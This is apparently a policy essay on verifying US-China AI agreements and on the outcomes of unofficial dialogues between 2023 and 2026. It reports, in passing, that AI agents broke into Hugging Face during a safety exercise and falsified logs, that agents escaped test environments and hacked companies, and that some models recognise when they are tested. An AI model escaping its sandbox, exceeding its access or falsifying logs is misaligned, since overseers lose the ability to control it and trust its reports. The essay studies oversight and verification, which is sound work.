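The lack of any measurement of AI behaviour matters less for agreements that limit inputs. Nuclear test bans prohibited explosions, which seismologists could detect, so nobody had to measure how good a country's warheads were. A limit on training computation works the same way, though the link between computation and danger is looser and changes every year.

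The most serious objection to the methods above is that they could expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to work out the structure of AI models and recover some of their weights. A probe that can recognise training may therefore also be useful for industrial espionage, and military data centres would be even more sensitive than commercial ones.

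One way to limit what the probe reveals is to put its electronics behind an information barrier like those developed for warheads, so that inspectors see only "training" or "no training". Another is to use the slow meter on the main supply, which should reveal much less because it takes two readings a second instead of millions. However, the barrier needs hardware that both sides trust, and the evidence for the slow meter so far comes only from a simulation.

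### What governments could promise now

Governments could already agree to declare every data centre above about 10 megawatts, list the chips inside and accept visits to count them. Rivals could check most of this with satellites, sales records and ordinary inspection. They might miss a site that a government was determined to hide, but one large enough for today's biggest training runs would be difficult to conceal.

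Methods for checking limits on training runs at declared sites need more research. Power meters, network devices and re-running of computations are all available, but nobody seems to have combined them on a large working cluster. Sealed safety tests are at a similar stage, with the added problem that some models recognise when they are being tested. No known method of checking for small hidden sites or copied weights, or of confirming complete incident reporting or human control of military decisions, would satisfy a suspicious rival.

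The most useful next experiment would probably have American engineers try to hide training from Chinese inspectors on a shared cluster, and then exchange roles. In the tests described here, the people who designed the detectors mostly designed the disguises too. The joint trial would not need a leading model or any secret data, and it could begin with a few hundred chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that enforcing American export controls could provide similar experience. Enforcement would test the equipment, but Chinese officials may be reluctant to accept a system that began as a way to keep chips out of their country.

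## What AI dialogues have produced so far

A joint trial would need American and Chinese organisations that already work together, and quite a few do. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have also made statements about AI and nuclear weapons, AI incidents and military decisions. Participants in the dialogues claim credit for the statement on nuclear weapons. None of the statements includes a way to check whether a government is keeping its word.

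### Who meets and what they publish

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began their dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The American side includes Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in the White House. The Chinese side has included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, supported the early meetings.

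The members talk in private and publish little. In 2020 Fu Ying and John Allen, then president of Brookings, wrote about the talks in the magazine *Noema*, and in 2024 the two sides released interim findings on how each understands a list of AI terms. These findings are modest but useful. Kimmel warns that Chinese and American officials may use words such as "security" and "controllability" differently, with one side meaning the protection of users and the other the protection of domestic technology from foreigners.

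The International Dialogues on AI Safety work quite differently. They bring together well-known computer scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings with local hosts such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The scientists meet for a few days and sign a public statement. They issued four between October 2023 and July 2025:

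| Meeting | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI systems should not cross five "red lines", including copying themselves without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | States should require developers to register models, and should fund research on verification |
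| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before release, and states should agree on red lines that others can verify |

A company with a $3 billion research budget could meet the spending target by relabelling $1 billion of ordinary security and reliability work as safety research. Inspectors would then have to argue about what counts as safety research, even though the target looks the easiest to check because it is a number.

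The red lines have a similar problem. One rules out AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, but the scientists gave no figure for "serious". According to VOA, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. That was close to the red line and may have crossed it, but the scientists' statement didn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether it had.

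The National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit that has run exchanges with China since 1972, holds several dialogues, including one on the digital economy. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* describes others. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs a broad economic dialogue that covers AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, attended several meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and found them substantive, partly because nobody had to reach a consensus that would become public.

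AI companies have also taken part. In 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The companies' presence matters more than that of weapons makers would have in Cold War talks, because private companies own most of the chips and models that an inspector would need to examine.

### A phrase that reached governments

The best textual evidence that wording passed from a dialogue to governments comes from the scientists' Beijing meeting. In March 2024 the scientists wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, more than two dozen governments listed AI copying itself "without explicit human approval or permission" among severe risks. Bengio had signed the Beijing text and chaired the scientific report that governments had commissioned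 for the summit, so the phrase could easily have reached them through him.

However, AI companies and independent testers had been studying self-copying since 2023, so officials could have taken the idea from them. The governments at Seoul also called it a risk to manage, which is weaker than prohibiting it. Even if the scientists did supply the wording, only the United States and its partners adopted it. China, whose agreement they most needed, did not sign.

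### Floating an idea before negotiating it

Sarah Beran, the National Committee's incoming president, has given the clearest account of an official using unofficial talks. China suspended military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that American officials floated ideas in second-track dialogues about how the military talks could resume, at what level and on what topics, then took those ideas back to formal channels and negotiated. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

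Most testimony about whether dialogue results reach governments comes from experts who hope that officials listened. Beran was one of the officials, so she knew what her own government did with the results. In her account, the ideas unexpectedly came from the government rather than the experts, and the government used the experts to find out, at little risk, how Beijing would react.

Beran's account still warrants caution, because Beran is about to run an organisation that holds such dialogues and no Chinese official has corroborated it. Relations were also improving in 2023, and both presidents wanted a successful summit, so they might well have restored military contacts without the unofficial talks. The talks probably made the negotiation easier and may have made it faster.

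The result was also a line of communication, which a government can ignore. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

### Did unofficial talks produce the 2024 nuclear statement?

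In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it the best documented AI commitment between them.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre and has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He was well placed to know what the experts discussed. To test the rest of his claim, one has to look at what governments were doing at the same time:

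| Date | Official step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France declare that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Early May 2024 | A US State Department official publicly asks China and Russia to make the same promise |
| Mid-May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold their first talks on AI, in Geneva |
| September 2024 | About 60 countries endorse a document on military AI with similar nuclear language, and China declines |
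| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

The United States had adopted the policy two years before Lima and was publicly asking China to match it, so the dialogues were not needed to supply the idea. If they were decisive, it was because they changed minds in China.

The dialogues may have helped bring about the promise. Chinese officials may have suspected that a short sentence about nuclear weapons would lead to demands for information about their arsenal, and Chinese experts who had discussed the subject for years could have reassured them. But the dialogues were already going on in September 2024, when China refused to endorse similar language, so they do not explain why it agreed two months later. Other circumstances had changed more, since China could now make the promise as one of two equal powers instead of joining a document that dozens of other countries had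 drafted, and Biden was about to leave office. Both leaders also gave up little by making the promise, because neither is likely to have wanted software to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

It is reasonable to conclude that the dialogues helped to prepare the statement, but Shanahan's claim that it was "only possible" with them is much stronger. It requires that the chance of a statement without the dialogues was zero, and nothing in the public record is a reason to put it that low. If the chance was instead 40% without the dialogues and 60% with them, then, given that the leaders did make a statement, there is about a one-in-three chance (20 ÷ 60) that they would not have done so without the dialogues.

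The official Geneva talks give his view some indirect support. On a Brookings podcast, Hass called the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic". He said neither side had done the diplomatic preparation, so they arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. Those officials had something to gain from experts who had been talking for five years.

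### May 2026: an announcement from one side

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covered beef, poultry, soybeans and 200 Boeing aircraft, but did not mention AI.

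The omission suggests that the subject ranked higher in Beijing's account of the visit than in Washington's. It does not show that Trump disagreed, and Hass took it as settled that both leaders had announced the talks. The two governments also differed over the summit's main phrase, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by stability.

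Hass reasoned that the presidents, knowing they would meet again in September, would not have raised expectations in May unless they wanted some progress by then. But shortly before the September summit, Kimmel found that there were still few details about the dialogue.

### September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

Xi's state visit to Washington produced matching US and Chinese texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

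Within a day, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would now use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to write "AI". The name hardly matters, but the governments differed over it even though it involved no secrets and required neither to give anything up.

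Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

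Specialists who spoke to VOA offered different definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country should trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's definition would produce many more calls. It would also be easier to apply, because a technician can confirm unauthorised access sooner than anyone can assess the harm.

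Triolo also pointed out that governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, a government might not learn of an incident, and a rival could not tell whether silence on the channel meant that nothing had happened, that a company had not told its government, or that the government had not passed the information on.

The channel's hardest task would be to show that an intrusion was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington calls to say it was an accident. It would make that call 90% of the time after a real accident, but might also make it 45% of the time after an attack, as a cover. The call should therefore raise Chinese confidence in an accident from 50% to only about 67% (0.9 ÷ 1.35). If Washington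 also had to hand over computer logs that matched the power company's own records, and a real attacker could do this only 10% of the time, confidence would rise to 90%. The victim's records would matter more than the sender's, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to falsify logs.

Each side can easily check one part of the agreement by calling the channel without warning and recording how long the other takes to answer. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have exchanged test messages around the clock for decades. Such a test would reveal no secrets, but it would show only that the channel was staffed, not that a leader would authorise an honest reply in a crisis.

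Little direct evidence shows that the dialogues led to the channel. The scientists at Venice had proposed much more demanding measures in 2024, including model registration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Anyone looking for a quick response would soon have thought of a hotline, just as reactor specialists would soon have thought of enriched fuel for Arak.

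### November 2026: two accounts of Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee, which runs some of the unofficial dialogues, what he expected from the next meeting. The two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech shows that the committee had access to a senior official, but it is not evidence that he took his policy from its members.

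Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC what they had agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from the interview:

- Humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

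These versions would have very different effects. Suppose a commander approves an air campaign, and software then chooses and attacks 500 targets. The first version would require a person to take part in all 500 decisions. Whether the campaign satisfied the second would depend on what counts as a major action. It would satisfy the third because a human was involved in launching it.

The Chinese account was different again. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), drawing on the official news agency, reports Xi as saying the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was Xi's proposal, and he did not mention weapons or military operations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account,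 both sides also promised more cooperation on AI. The Czech site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry had named no specific limits on military systems.

The Chinese wording is broader than Bessent's in that it would cover a civilian AI system that escaped its operators. It may be narrower in another way, because an autonomous drone might count as being under human control if an officer could switch it off, even if no person approved its attacks. China took a similar line in earlier United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where it described the unacceptable kind as one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started.

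American policy is also open to interpretation. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also said he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. On the day of the summit, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported that he rejected global rules.

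No joint text had clarified this by the end of November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Sky News Arabia reported in early December that the two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, so there was no G20 text to compare yet.

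The 2024 Lima statement is narrower than the 2026 Shenzhen understanding, but it is a firmer commitment because both governments published the same promise. An American official described the Shenzhen promise, but the Chinese government had not repeated it.

### The record side by side

The table includes the scientists' red lines for comparison, although they are only a recommendation.

| Output | Who agreed | Undertaking | Terms defined? | Checking provided? | Evidence of unofficial influence |
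|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Resume talks between the armed forces | Level and topics left to officials | None needed, since both attend | Beran's first-hand account |
| Scientists' red lines, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | AI should not copy itself without human approval, among others | Partly | None | They are the unofficial output; similar words at Seoul |
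| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in both governments' accounts | Keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | None | Shanahan's testimony, but US policy since 2022 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to China | Hold a dialogue between the governments on AI | No | None needed, since both attend | No direct evidence |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments, in near-identical texts | Exchange views, and "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | No, "incident" left open | None, though each side can test the line | Earlier proposals by scientists, but no trace of transfer |
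| Shenzhen, November 2026 (American account) | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | No | None | No direct evidence |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Chinese account) | Xi proposed it; both promised more AI cooperation | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | No | None | No direct evidence |

The best evidence that the dialogues had influence concerns the resumption of military talks, which had nothing to do with limiting AI. The three outputs of 2026 came within seven months, a faster pace than any earlier outputs. At the time, some dialogue participants thought the Trump administration was paying less attention to them than its predecessors had.

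The two talks and the incident channel are also the only government commitments that a rival can see being kept, because officials will know whether they met or received a call. For the promises about nuclear and military decisions, the technical studies found no known method for a rival to check whether a person was really in control.

### Whether dialogue is preparing the ground

Participants see these outputs as the early part of a long process. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have lasted seven years, through the Taiwan crisis, the balloon dispute and several rounds of chip restrictions. Hass says progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. Shanahan has noticed a change among the Chinese experts, who now say AI is too important not to discuss, even though they see their country as behind. If something alarming happens and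 leaders want an agreement quickly, people who already know each other's objections could save months.

This defence is reasonable, and the Group of Scientific Experts also waited years for treaty talks. But it had a tested monitoring system by the time those talks began, whereas the AI dialogues have so far produced statements, definitions and personal contacts.

A less hopeful view is that governments like talks because talks require little of them. Kimmel concedes to critics of Beijing that both governments may talk and do nothing in order to fill out a list of summit results, look responsible or delay binding rules. He also recalls Xi's 2015 promise in Washington that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping its companies. The agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.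 A commitment to "human control" could prove just as hard to enforce.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits. Kimmel sees a parallel with nuclear weapons, where China seems to be building towards parity before it will negotiate. He doubts proposals such as Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, because Beijing may see such a deal as a disguised attempt to contain China.

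Kimmel also surveyed seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work. They rated 12 possible topics for official talks, from 1 to 5, for value and for the chance of real progress. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

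The samples are tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, its average would have risen by almost 0.3. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect, because people in unofficial talks meet the Chinese experts who are willing to attend, while former officials remember the agreements that failed. The officials' experience seems more relevant for predicting what governments will sign, though it may make them slow to notice that the technology has changed what both sides fear.

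Scott Kennedy, who runs the Center for Strategic and International Studies dialogue, takes a position between the two. He thinks unofficial talks can gain time and prepare for official ones, but that they cannot make up for missing leadership and need some support from both governments to work. In November 2026, both governments supported talks but showed much less support for limits.

Chip controls obstruct verification more directly than general mistrust does. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The easiest AI commitment to verify would be a declaration of large data centres and their chips. But Washington could use an honest Chinese declaration to learn which restricted chips had reached China and to help close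 the routes they took. Even if Washington promised not to do this, Beijing could not verify that it kept the promise.
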